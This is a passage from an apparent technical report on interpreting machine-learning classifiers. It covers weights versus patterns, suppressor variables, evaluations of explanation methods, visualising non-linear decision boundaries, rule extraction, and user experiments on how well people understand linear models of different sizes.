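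Suppose every attribute has an average of zero. The backward model is ŝ = Wᵀx, where W has one column of weights for each signal, ᵀ turns columns into rows, and ŝ is the estimate of the signals. The forward model is

x = Aŝ + ε,

where A is the unknown *pattern* and ε is the part of the attributes that has no correlation with ŝ. Multiply both sides on the right by ŝᵀ and average over all cases. The term with ε averages to zero, which leaves

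average of xŝᵀ = A Σŝ,

where Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the estimated signals, a table of their variances and covariances. Replacing ŝᵀ on the left with xᵀW turns that side into Σₓ W, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the attributes. Dividing out Σŝ then gives

A = Σₓ W Σŝ⁻¹.

A two-class classifier has a single score, so each entry in A is the covariance between an attribute and the score, divided by the variance of the score. This is how much the attribute rises on average when the score rises by 1.

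In the heartbeat example, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. With weights of (1, −1), the entries of Σₓ W are 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0. The score is s, which has a variance of 1, so dividing by that variance changes nothing. The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows the signal in the first channel only.

The correction also removes the puzzle about correlated attributes. If x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ differs from it by a random error of about 0.001, then 3x₁ and 103x₁ − 100x₂ both have the pattern (0.33, 0.33). But the pattern still depends on units, as the weights do, because changing an attribute from metres to centimetres divides its weight by 100 and multiplies its pattern entry by 100.

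Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated data sets with 64 channels, arranged in a square. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a strong disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the signal's true layout, and two kinds of regularisation raised this to 0.65 and 0.76. The patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. All the weight vectors had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, and these weights were so consistent across data sets that a statistical test would have found them significant.

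One of the two kinds of regularisation sets many weights to exactly zero. This did not solve the problem, because the suppressor may be needed to predict well, so it can still be among the few features with nonzero weights.

Real recordings gave similar results. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components from the brain waves of a person resting with their eyes closed. A single electrical source in the brain could explain each component's pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The corresponding weights fitted such a source poorly, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.56.

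### What the correction cannot do

The derivation assumes that the models are linear, that no estimated signal is a combination of the others, and that the remaining noise is uncorrelated with the estimates. A forward model that meets the last condition always exists, even for a bad classifier, so the formula can't be used to detect that a classifier has found the wrong signal. Any noise left in the score also appears in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

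An attribute may also appear in the pattern because it reflects another process that accompanies the signal. If a brain region for attention is active whenever a person moves a hand, the pattern for hand movement will include it. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the brain or the design of the experiment links the two processes.

For classifiers fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each attribute and the class. An analyst could calculate these covariances one attribute at a time without training a classifier. The correction then describes the attributes soundly but does not show how the classifier combines them. The pattern also cannot replace the weights in a calculation. In the heartbeat example, using (1, 0) as weights gives s + d, which brings back all the noise.

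*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the correction but uses only the size of each entry, because the choice of class labels, regularisation and correlations between sources can all affect the sign.

Weights and patterns give the same ranking if the attributes are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Haufe and colleagues say that the channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated. Few medical or financial data sets are likely to have uncorrelated attributes either.

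### Tests of explanation methods

Many programs calculate an importance score for each attribute of a trained model, partly so that people don't have to read the model itself. Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested whether such methods avoid suppressors. They used 64-pixel images with the same layout as the earlier simulation, so any importance given to the right half was an error. They trained linear classifiers on 100 data sets of 1,000 images each. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost always right.

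Each method was scored by the chance that it ranks a random signal pixel above a random pixel without signal, so guessing would score 0.5. LIME, a popular method that fits a small linear model around one case, had a median score of about 0.6. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one attribute's values and measures how much worse the predictions become. It even gave more importance to the corner with only the disturbance than to the corner with only the signal. SHAP, which uses game theory to divide a prediction among the attributes, did moderately well. The pattern of Haufe and colleagues and several related methods scored close to 1.

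Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues then proved the earlier simulation result for two attributes. Permutation importance, partial dependence plots and the weights themselves all assign importance to the suppressor whenever its noise correlates with the noise in the other attribute, while the pattern assigns it exactly zero. *cc-Shapley* reports that work in 2025 extended the finding to models that add up one curve per attribute.

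Another remedy is to remove the correlations before training. *Whitening* transforms the attributes so that each has a variance of 1 and none correlates with another. *Improving clinical interpretability of linear neuroimaging models through feature whitening* reports that this made the weights for brain regions easier to interpret without making the predictions worse. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested 16 explanation methods with five transformations of this kind on small images of block shapes against a correlated background. On average, three of the five made the explanations almost as good as those for images with uncorrelated backgrounds. The gains varied considerably by explanation method and model type.

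The heartbeat example shows why whitening is only a partial solution. A common version called sphering turns the weights (1, −1) into (0.89, −0.45), so the second weight shrinks but does not vanish. The second attribute also changes to (3x₂ − x₁)/√5, which equals (2d − s)/√5 and so contains some of the signal with its sign reversed. The weight is accurate for this new attribute but will mislead anyone who still thinks it applies to the heartbeat channel.

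### Using an attribute and being related to the class

These tests arguably count a correct answer as an error, since the classifier does use x₂ and predicts less well without it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues distinguish attributes that influence a model from attributes that are related to the class, and they chose the second as their standard because people usually interpret importance that way. The right standard depends on the purpose. An engineer deciding which sensors to keep needs to know that the heartbeat channel improves the predictions, whereas a surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut needs to know that the channel contains no signal from the brain function in question.

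The difference matters when people check a classifier for discrimination. A large weight on an applicant's sex may mean that a lender's classifier uses sex as evidence about repayment, or, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out, only that it uses sex to remove related variation from another attribute, as the blood marker classifier does. The same paper warns about explanations that list what people could change to get a different result, because changing a suppressor changes the score but not the outcome it is supposed to predict.

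Suppression is also easy to mistake for a *shortcut*, where a model relies on something that goes along with the class only in the training data, such as a watermark on most of the photographs of one class. A model that relies on the watermark fails when it is missing, but a model that uses a suppressor can still work when the suppressor is absent, according to *Feature salience* (2026). In the heartbeat example, a recording without any heartbeat has x₁ = s and x₂ = 0, so x₁ − x₂ is still exactly s. The paper adds that importance scores alone can't distinguish suppression from a shortcut.

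### Sums of unlike quantities

Even with uncorrelated attributes and sensible units, a reader may not know what the sum means, as in Rüping's example of 0.5 × blood pressure − 1.2 × heart rate. A patient with a blood pressure of 120 and a heart rate of 70 scores 60 − 84 = −24, and so does a patient with a blood pressure of 144 and a heart rate of 80. In this sum, ten extra heartbeats per minute cancel out 24 extra units of blood pressure, and a doctor has no obvious reason to accept or reject that ratio.

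A doctor may still be able to say whether two such patients are equally ill. Rüping compares this kind of knowledge to driving. Experienced drivers can hardly write down a complete model of how they drive, but an instructor can correct a learner in a particular situation. Experts can't use such knowledge to check a linear rule directly, which is one reason he advises using examples. One way to turn the rule into examples is to show pairs of cases with equal scores. A few pairs of cases are enough to show the exchange rate in a sum of two attributes, but a sum of 20 attributes has 190 exchange rates, one for each pair of attributes.

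### Hundreds of weights

People often look only at the largest few weights in a long list. How much this leaves out depends on how evenly the weights are spread. If d attributes have equal weights, any seven of them account for 7/d of the sum of the squared weights, which is the squared length of the normal. If the attributes are also standardised and uncorrelated, those seven contribute the same share of the score's variance.

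The last column of the table shows how often the sum of only seven attributes gives the same class as the full sum. The calculation assumes normally distributed attributes and a threshold that splits the cases in half, so a coin toss would match the full sum's class 50% of the time.

| Attributes (d) | Share of squared length in seven | Agreement with the full classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 82% |
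| 20 | 35% | 70% |
| 100 | 7% | 59% |
| 256 | 2.7% | 55% |

This shortcut works worst when the weights are equal, but equal weights are the easiest to describe. A reader can replace all 256 with the instruction to add up all the inputs, as with the three signs of pancreatitis. Long lists of weights are hardest to understand when the weights are spread widely and follow no simple rule.

*Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2025) gives a real example with 256 attributes. A Hopfield network is a simple artificial memory that stores information as patterns of activity across its units. The task was to distinguish three kinds of state: learned states, which the network had received in training; prototypes, which were typical of a group of learned states; and spurious states, which were neither.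 The attributes were the energies of the network's 256 units, sorted from most to least stable. One of the classifiers was a linear support vector machine with a separate hyperplane for each class, or 768 weights in all.

McAlister and colleagues could not draw the hyperplanes, but they plotted each list of weights as a curve. The curve for learned states was almost flat except at the unstable end, where the weights were large. They concluded that very high energy in the least stable units distinguishes learned states from the others, which matches the data. The curve for spurious states was harder to explain. It had large negative weights at both ends, which suggests that spurious states have unusually low energy in their least stable units. But prototypes, the class most similar to spurious states, have even lower energy there. They suggest that the weights at that end probably separate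 spurious states from learned ones, and comment that "reasoning about high dimensional space is tricky".

They still call the classifier interpretable, and the first curve supports this claim. All 256 attributes have the same unit and a natural order, so a reader can take in a flat stretch of 200 weights as a single chunk. If the attributes were 256 medical measurements, such as blood pressure and age, they would have no such order, and a plot of their weights would have no meaningful shape.

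The smoothness of the curves also depends on the regularisation, which the analysts adjusted partly to make the weights easier to read. Neighbouring values in a sorted list usually correlate strongly, so quite different weights might classify the states almost as well. McAlister and colleagues interpret the size of each weight as the importance of that unit's energy, without converting the weights into a pattern. Some of the puzzling weights for spurious states could therefore be suppressing variation that the classes share.

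### Whether linear models are interpretable

*ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) defends the common view that linear models are highly interpretable. A hyperplane has a simple geometric meaning, and each weight gives the strength of one attribute in the calculation. The attributes' contributions are added together, without interactions. Linear models are also the only kind in which the same change in an attribute always changes the score by the same amount.

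This last property holds despite the problems with units, correlation and suppressors. In 103x₁ − 100x₂, raising x₁ by 1 while holding x₂ fixed always adds 103, even if no real case changes in that way. Räz limits his claim to understanding the function a model computes, and treats the relationship between the model and the world as a separate question. On this view, a clinician who thinks men are less prone to the disease has understood the classifier correctly but drawn a false conclusion about patients. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) makes a similar distinction. People can see how a linear classifier of brain images calculates a result, but they cannot easily deduce why it gives weight to a particular area.

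Räz defends something closer to mental fit. Suppressors mainly make it harder to understand how the attributes relate to the class, which was Breiman's aim. A large number of attributes threatens mental fit more directly. Räz accepts the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's objection that with many attributes the calculation becomes harder and people may lose their overall picture of the model, but he replies that this is true of every kind of model.

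Lipton also objected that linear models often need specially constructed attributes to match the accuracy of more complex models, and that these attributes can make the linear models harder to interpret. Räz sets this aside as a question about the model and the world. That reply is less convincing, because the reader also has to understand the constructed attributes. If one input is 0.5 × blood pressure − 1.2 × heart rate, its weight gives the effect of changing a quantity that the reader can't picture.

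In 2018, Lipton made the stronger claim that a linear model with enough attributes can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Räz's reply that size makes every kind of model less transparent does not answer this, because Lipton compares models of different sizes. A network with two inputs, two intermediate units and one output has nine numbers, and a person can work out its answer by hand in a minute or two. A hyperplane with 256 attributes has 257 numbers. However, a reader of the hyperplane needs only one of those numbers to learn what happens when one attribute rises by 1. A reader of the network has to choose a starting case, calculate the output twice, and repeat this for other cases because the answer may differ.

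## Non-linear decision surfaces

An attribute's effect can differ from case to case in a neural network because the network's boundary bends. No single list of weights describes such a boundary, so a learning program instead has to store the terms of a polynomial, a set of past cases, or layers of hyperplanes.

### Polynomials, stored cases and layers

In a polynomial, attributes multiply themselves and one another. Suppose a classifier accepts an iris as Versicolor if its petal, plotted as a point, lies within 1 cm of a prototype 4.3 cm long and 1.3 cm wide. The region is a circle, but multiplying out its equation gives

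length² + width² − 8.6 × length − 2.6 × width + 19.18 < 0.

The prototype no longer appears in the formula. A reader can recover it by halving 8.6 and 2.6, but someone used to hyperplanes may read −8.6 as a weight and conclude that a longer petal always makes Versicolor more likely, which is true only up to 4.3 cm.

A complete polynomial of degree p in d attributes has C(d + p, p) terms, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

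| Attributes (d) | Terms at degree 2 | Terms at degree 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 66 | 286 |
| 20 | 231 | 1,771 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 176,851 |

Of the 176,851 terms in the last row, 161,700 multiply three different attributes.

A support vector machine with a *kernel* stores cases instead of terms:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b.

Each xᵢ is a training case that the program has kept (a support vector). Its class, yᵢ, is written as +1 or −1, and αᵢ is its weight. The kernel k measures how similar the stored case is to the new case x. A common choice is the radial basis function exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The number γ controls how quickly it falls.

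Suppose the program has kept one Versicolor (4.3 cm by 1.3 cm, y = −1) and one Virginica (5.5 cm by 2.0 cm, y = +1), with both weights and γ equal to 1 and b equal to 0. A new flower measuring 5.0 cm by 1.7 cm has a similarity of 0.52 to the Versicolor and 0.71 to the Virginica. The score is 0.71 − 0.52 = 0.19, so the classifier labels the flower Virginica. With only these two cases, the boundary is a straight line halfway between them, and adding more cases bends it.

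Two stored flowers are easy to compare with a third, but 200 stored cases with 20 attributes contain 4,000 measurements, none of which is an attribute's weight. To learn how petal length affects the prediction, the reader would have to work out how changing it alters all 200 similarities. Rüping points out that some kernels allow a shorter form. With a linear kernel, the sum reduces to a single normal vector. With a polynomial kernel, a computer can expand the sum into an ordinary polynomial, though the reader then has to interpret as many terms as were counted above. The radial basis function has no exact equivalent of this kind.

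A layered network feeds the results of several hyperplanes into further weighted sums. The following one, with two intermediate units, answers yes when exactly one of two yes/no attributes is present:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

yes if h₁ − 2h₂ > 0.5.

For (1, 0), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the total is 1 and the answer is yes. For (1, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the total is 0 and the answer is no. Both attributes have positive weights in both units, yet adding x₁ changes the answer from no to yes when x₂ is absent and from yes to no when x₂ is present.

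Each unit of this kind outputs either zero or a positive number. The network behaves like a single weighted sum until a unit switches between the two, which changes the weights of that sum. A network with ten attributes, 20 such units and one output has only 241 parameters, but its 20 hyperplanes can divide the attribute space into as many as 616,666 regions, each with its own effective weights. A reader could check all 241 parameters and still not know which effective weights apply in which region.

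### No single effect

The pancreatitis formula from the start of the report, x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃, gives the exact effect of a typical scan finding, x₃. Changing x₃ from 0 to 1 adds x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ to the total. This is 1 if the patient has exactly one of the other two signs, and 0 if they have neither or both. The average effect over the four combinations of those signs is 0.5, which is not the effect for any patient.

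How much the scan counts therefore depends on the values of other attributes. A polynomial at least shows which ones, because they appear in the same terms as the scan. In a sum of radial basis functions, every attribute affects every similarity, so the effect of one can depend on all the others.

### More slices than anyone can look at

A plot can make a non-linear boundary easier to interpret when there are only two attributes, because it shows the whole boundary and people can take in a curve at a glance. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and plotting any pair requires fixed values for the other eight attributes. Using five levels for each of the eight gives 5⁸ = 390,625 plots per pair. At one plot per second, viewing a single pair would take four and a half days without a break, and viewing all 45 would take more than six months.

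Most of those slices would show combinations of values that hardly ever occur. *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models* (2021) therefore proposes showing mainly slices that lie near many real cases or where the models behave in interesting ways. The paper describes the technique as useful for up to 30 attributes. It makes exploration practical, but a viewer who has seen 50 well-chosen slices still has to guess the shape of the surface between them.

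### Shadows and slices

A *projection* avoids choosing values for the other attributes by flattening all the cases onto one plane. A *tour* shows a smooth sequence of projections from changing angles. But projections can hide curved boundaries, much as a hollow ball and a solid one cast the same shadow. Laa, Cook and Valencia (2019), in *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*, show a support vector machine that classifies wines by five attributes. Its boundary looks almost straight in projection, but is visibly curved near the centre when they display only the points close to the viewing plane.

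Slices become emptier as the number of attributes grows. Laa and her co-authors give a formula for the share of points that a slice contains when the points are spread evenly through a ball. A slice that includes everything within 10% of the ball's radius from the viewing plane contains 15% of the points in three dimensions, 0.25% in five and about one in 20 million in ten. They compensate by making the slice thicker, with a default distance of 10% of the radius in three dimensions and 46% in five. The same rule gives 75% in ten dimensions, and a slice that thick is not very different from a shadow.

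With four attributes, a patient expert can still learn a good deal about a model's decision surface. In *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours*, Laa, Aumann and colleagues (2022) compared two models that classify penguins into three species by bill length, bill depth, flipper length and body mass. They used both models to classify a dense grid of imaginary penguins, rotated the results by hand, cut a slice through the centre and then moved the slice. In one view, which left out bill depth, the real penguins formed three separate clusters but the models' predicted regions overlapped. Rotating bill depth into the view removed most of the overlap.

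They could then see that a random forest had placed one boundary too close to the Chinstrap penguins, while a linear method had placed it better. Accuracy figures alone would not have given them this understanding of the surface. However, viewers had to know which attribute to rotate. The grid also grows quickly. With ten values per attribute, four attributes require 10,000 imaginary penguins and ten attributes require ten billion.

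Projections can also make a flat boundary look curved. *Linguistic Firewall* (2026) describes a system that routes requests among AI agents using a hyperplane in 768 dimensions. The paper's two-dimensional picture shows a curved boundary, which it explains as an artefact of the projection. The coloured regions come from a second, non-linear classifier trained on the projected points, so the curve is that classifier's boundary, not the router's.

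Rüping tried to choose the viewing directions from the classifier itself. A kernel machine in effect replaces the attributes with a much longer list, and its boundary in this larger space is a hyperplane. *Kernel principal component analysis* finds the directions in the larger space along which the cases vary most, but these may have little to do with the classes. Rüping's version, *projected* kernel principal component analysis, takes the hyperplane's normal, the direction perpendicular to it, as the first direction and then looks for variation only at right angles to that normal. A viewer can then distinguish the structure that the classifier uses from the structure it does not use.

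Rüping tested the method on the iris data, with a classifier that separated Setosa from the other two varieties. In the ordinary analysis, the ten largest components had correlations with the classifier's weights of 0.03 to 0.21 in absolute value. In his version, all ten correlations were zero apart from rounding error. The method guarantees that result, so it confirms that the algebra works but doesn't show whether the plots help anyone. Each new direction is also a weighted sum of similarities to the training cases, which makes the axis hard to name. Rüping left users to work out from the plots whether the classifier had missed something.

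### Maps and measurements of the boundary

To draw a *decision map*, a newer kind of picture, a program converts each point on a flat page back into an imaginary case, runs the classifier on it and colours the point by the predicted class. Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *LCIP* that existing methods can reach only a fixed, surface-like part of the attribute space. Although it looks complete, the map shows where the boundaries cross that surface but not what lies on either side of it.

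Their remedy lets the user pull part of the surface towards a chosen case, so that it passes through regions that a fixed map would leave out. They demonstrate it by editing images, such as making a frowning dog smile, where the user can see the change at once. With 20 blood measurements, it would be much harder to see what moving the surface had changed. The user also has to remember the surface's earlier positions.

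Other recent work changes which cases the map places close together. *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems* (Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines a method that uses the class labels with one that ignores them, and applies the resulting maps to problems in chemistry. *ShapDBM* (2026) arranges cases by their Shapley values, the shares SHAP gives to each attribute. On three data sets, its maps were as good as or better than ordinary decision maps by the paper's quality measures. But neighbours on such a map are cases the classifier treats alike for similar reasons, and their actual measurements may be quite different.

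In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used a flat cross-section instead of a projection, so distances within the picture are correct. They centred the cross-section on a photograph and extended it in directions where the boundary is close. They also measured the boundary in many dimensions at once. For each of 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they searched for the shortest route to another class, then repeated the search in directions at right angles to those already found.

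The boundary was close in dozens of directions. The change needed to reach it became visible only beyond the 50th direction for an ordinary network, and at about the 20th for a network trained to resist deliberately altered images. That kind of training also made the boundary flatter. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the network's design did.

These measurements describe the surface accurately, and an engineer can use them to judge how easily a small change to an image will fool the network. They are little help to someone who wants to know what makes the network label a photograph as a dog. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so a cross-section shows only two of 3,072 dimensions, and each axis is a pattern of tiny pixel changes that has no name.

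### Averaging over the other attributes

A *partial dependence plot* shows one attribute at a time. To find the height of the curve at age 40, a program sets every person's age to 40, leaves their other attributes unchanged and averages the model's predictions. It repeats this for the other ages. A model with ten attributes needs ten curves instead of millions of slices.

Averaging can hide interactions. For the network that outputs yes when exactly one of two attributes is present, both curves are flat if the attributes are independent and each is present in half the cases, which suggests that neither matters. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure this loss by adding up the curves' values for a new case and checking how well the total reproduces the model's prediction. They prove that, if the attributes are independent, no other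 sum of one-attribute curves can do better on average, and the remaining error consists entirely of interactions.

Drawing a separate curve for each case can recover the interactions. *FINCH* (2025) describes such plots as more detailed than partial dependence plots but more cluttered. With a thousand patients, the plot for each attribute has a thousand curves, and the reader can see that the attribute's effect differs between patients but not which other attribute is responsible.

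Correlated attributes cause a different problem. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) gives the example of age and the highest heart rate reached in a stress test, which falls as people get older. A partial dependence plot for heart rate would include predictions for 80-year-olds with the heart rates of 20-year-olds. The model has no training cases like these to learn from, but its predictions for them still enter the average.

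In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) generated 200 cases in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the true outcome was x₁ + x₂², plus some noise, then trained a neural network on them. He did this 50 times. The networks accounted for 96.5 to 97.5% of the variation in the outcome, close to the theoretical limit of about 97.2%. Yet many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use, because accuracy on realistic cases does not constrain what a network predicts for unrealistic ones.

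Apley's alternative, *accumulated local effects*, divides the range of x₁ into short intervals. For the real cases in each interval, it calculates how much the prediction changes when x₁ moves from one end of the interval to the other and everything else stays the same. It averages these changes within each interval, then adds up the averages from left to right. The resulting curves were close to the truth in all 50 runs.

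These curves still can't show the effect of an attribute that interacts with another, because it has no single effect. If the model is x₁x₂ and the two attributes follow standard normal distributions with correlation ρ, the partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat, while Apley's curve is ρ(x₁² − 1), a U shape when ρ is positive. But raising x₁ by 1 changes the output by x₂, which may be positive or negative. Apley concluded that people shouldn't interpret either curve alone when interactions are strong.

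Selbæk and Hammer found that, on 13 real data sets, 48% of the results from other explanation methods exceeded what would be the maximum if the attributes were independent. With correlated attributes, adding up the partial dependence curves sometimes reproduced the model worse than always predicting its average. Correlations affect rankings of attributes too. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that measures that take correlations into account often disagree drastically with measures that don't. Selbæk and Hammer stress that their test measures how much information a formula can extract from the curves, not how much a person can understand.

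### Shortening the sum

Another approach keeps the kernel formula but reduces the number of stored cases. Rüping looked for a *pre-image*, a single case, usually invented, whose similarity curve comes as close as possible to the whole sum. In his illustration, with only one attribute, the original machine was a sum of 51 bell-shaped terms and a constant. He replaced the terms with

−1.340 × exp(−0.397(x − 1.916)²).

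A reader can see at once that the score dips around 1.9. But the term is negative everywhere, so the reader also needs a constant to know where the score crosses zero. With one attribute, a plot of the original sum would have been just as clear.

On 18 real data sets, the number of invented cases needed varied widely. On breast cancer data, two were enough for an error rate of 3.5%, and ten reduced it only to 2.6%. On digit data, one, two or three gave an error rate of about 50%, no better than guessing, while ten reduced it to 0.3%. When each bell curve could have its own width, two cases were enough for the digit data. But on the ionosphere radar data, ten such cases gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 6% when all the widths were equal.

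Ten cases are much better than hundreds, and a reader can think about them one at a time. But each is still a complete list of attribute values, and an invented patient may have a combination of values that no doctor has seen. The classifier's answer is also still a sum of similarities, which is hard to calculate mentally.

### Extracting rules

Rules would avoid the arithmetic. Rüping proved that, under mild conditions, a finite set of rules can match a continuous classifier as closely as desired. Each rule defines a box by setting limits on the attributes, but the proof does not establish how many boxes are needed. Even the sloping line between two iris varieties becomes a staircase when approximated with boxes, and a closer fit requires more steps.

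The best-known extraction program at the time was Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996. It grows a decision tree, using the original classifier to label as many invented cases as it needs. At each stage, it expands the branch where it estimates that the tree and the classifier disagree on the most cases. Deciding which cases to invent is difficult. Rüping objected that estimating how real cases are distributed is harder than extracting the rules, and that a poor estimate leads to branches for cases that never occur.

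He also asked whether extraction achieves anything beyond ordinary tree learning. A tree trained directly on the data will often agree with the support vector machine because both are usually right. For each of the 18 data sets, he trained one tree on the true classes and another on the machine's answers, then counted how often each disagreed with the machine on test cases. The second tree was significantly closer to the machine on only seven data sets for linear machines and seven for machines with radial basis functions. Some gains were large, such as on a physics data set, where disagreement with the radial basis machine fell from 29% to 15%. On the digits, the second tree disagreed with the machine slightly more often than the first, at 1.5% against 0.8%.

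Rüping also compared the second tree with a hypothetical perfect extractor. An extractor that agrees with the machine on all n test cases might still disagree on others, so he assumed a true disagreement rate of 1/(n + 2). On six data sets with linear machines and five with radial basis machines, the tree was not significantly worse than this standard in any of ten rounds of testing. He concluded that the simple method is already optimal for most problems.

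His figures support a weaker conclusion. Each of the ten rounds on the 150 irises had about 15 test cases, which puts the "perfect" rate at 1/17, or 6%, and makes a difference hard to detect. On six data sets with linear machines and seven with radial basis machines, the tree was significantly worse in all ten rounds. People would most want a translation of these surfaces, and a standard tree did not provide an accurate one. Both tests measured agreement but not the tree's size, so a tree could pass them and still have too many branches to read.

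### Several hyperplanes per class

The *Geometric Mixture Classifier* builds curved boundaries out of flat pieces. Prasanth and Sharma (2025), in *Geometric Mixture Classifier (GMC)*, give each class several hyperplanes, so that a class with separate clusters can have one for each. Every plane m of class c produces an ordinary weighted sum z, and the class's score is a soft version of the largest:

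s_c = (1/α) log Σₘ exp(α z_{c,m}).

As α increases, the score approaches the true maximum. The model predicts the class with the highest score. It also outputs each plane's *responsibility*, its share of the sum inside the logarithm. If a class has two planes with sums of 1.0 and 0.9 and α is 6, their responsibilities are 65% and 35%.

The mixture fits the data well. On two interlocking crescents, it was right 94.8% of the time and logistic regression 86.0%. On breast cancer data, the figures were 97.0% and 94.7%. The two methods tied at 97.3% on the iris data. On images of digits, a radial basis machine scored 98.1% and the mixture 96.3%.

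One plane usually dominates a class's score. Across five data sets, the largest responsibility averaged between 97% and 99%, so the program can nearly always identify that plane. Prasanth and Sharma present this as built-in interpretability, and it does give the reader one list of weights to examine instead of hundreds of stored cases.

But the weights of the active plane don't show how changing an attribute will affect a class's probability, because that also depends on the other classes' scores. Suppose petal width has a weight of 3 in the active Versicolor plane and 5 in the strongest Virginica plane. A wider petal then raises Versicolor's score but lowers its probability, because Virginica's score rises more. To see this, the reader has to subtract one plane's weights from the other's, and the result changes when a different plane becomes active. The difference is an ordinary normal,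 which units, correlations and suppressors can make misleading.

Sometimes the weights apply to new features computed from the original attributes. When the data has many attributes, the program may first combine them into principal components. When the boundary is strongly curved, it can replace the attributes with cosines of their randomly weighted sums. Someone who knows only the original measurements can't interpret the weights that define a plane in the new space.

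The planes also may not match anything a person would recognise. Prasanth and Sharma write that the model gives more planes to complicated digits such as 8 and fewer to simple ones such as 1, but in their own usage figures two planes share the 8s and three share the 1s. They also did not test whether people could predict or explain the model's answers.

The breast cancer data has 30 attributes, and the model uses two planes for each of the two classes. Naming the active plane and its strongest rival reduces the weights a doctor has to read from 120 to 60, or to 30 if one plane's weights are subtracted from the other's. This makes the model easier to break into parts than a kernel machine, but the doctor still has to understand a hyperplane with 30 weights for each patient.

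## Experiments on understanding as the number of attributes grows

Few researchers have given people the same kind of numeric model in different sizes to test whether 30 weights are harder to understand than two, as they appear to be. The experiments that come closest used models with two to 12 attributes. Most set a *simulation task*, in which a person sees a case and has to work out what the model will predict for it.

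### Two attributes or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, describe four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with the help of a linear model. The apartments were on New York's Upper West Side. The model's output was a price, not a class, but it used the same kind of weighted sum as a hyperplane. One version had two attributes, with the price in dollars:

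price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000.

The other version kept these numbers and added weights for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. For the ordinary apartments in the experiments, both versions predicted the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so the experimenters could vary the mental fit while keeping the data fit the same.

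The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. Each of the others saw one version of the model, with its weights either displayed or hidden. Everyone saw all eight attributes of each apartment. The participants with a model practised on ten apartments. For each new apartment, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and estimated the price themselves.

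People who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions much better than any other group. People who saw eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw none. The test statistics imply that showing the weights improved the guesses by about 0.8 standard deviations with two attributes and worsened them by about 0.3 with eight. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors had not planned to single out the eight-weight group, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 new people and with prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the United States.

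Better simulation did not lead people to follow the model more closely. The group shown two weights and the group with eight hidden weights gave price estimates equally far from the model's predictions, although the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference. Participants would have made smaller errors on average by copying the model's prediction.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw the model, so the experimenters could measure how far they moved towards its prediction. Someone who goes from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1 million has moved half the distance. The two groups again did not differ significantly in this measure.

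The experimenters included a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people notice a model's mistakes. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted a price of about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than for the same apartment with one bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. The number of attributes had no strong effect.

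The harm from visible weights disappeared in the third experiment, where participants first wrote down their own price. In the earlier experiments, they made their final estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction, which was too high if they had guessed accurately. A fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-attribute model and left out the guessing step. Visible weights again made people correct the model less, but the difference was no longer significant when the screen showed a warning about the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

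These experiments are large and their main results repeat, but they compare only two sizes of one model, so they can't show whether understanding declines steadily from two to eight attributes or drops at some point in between. Besides being longer, the eight-attribute version was harder because it gave total rooms a negative weight to correct for correlations with bedrooms and bathrooms, much as a suppressor does. A participant could easily have read this as a sign that buyers dislike extra rooms, or that the model was wrong.

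### Operations instead of attributes

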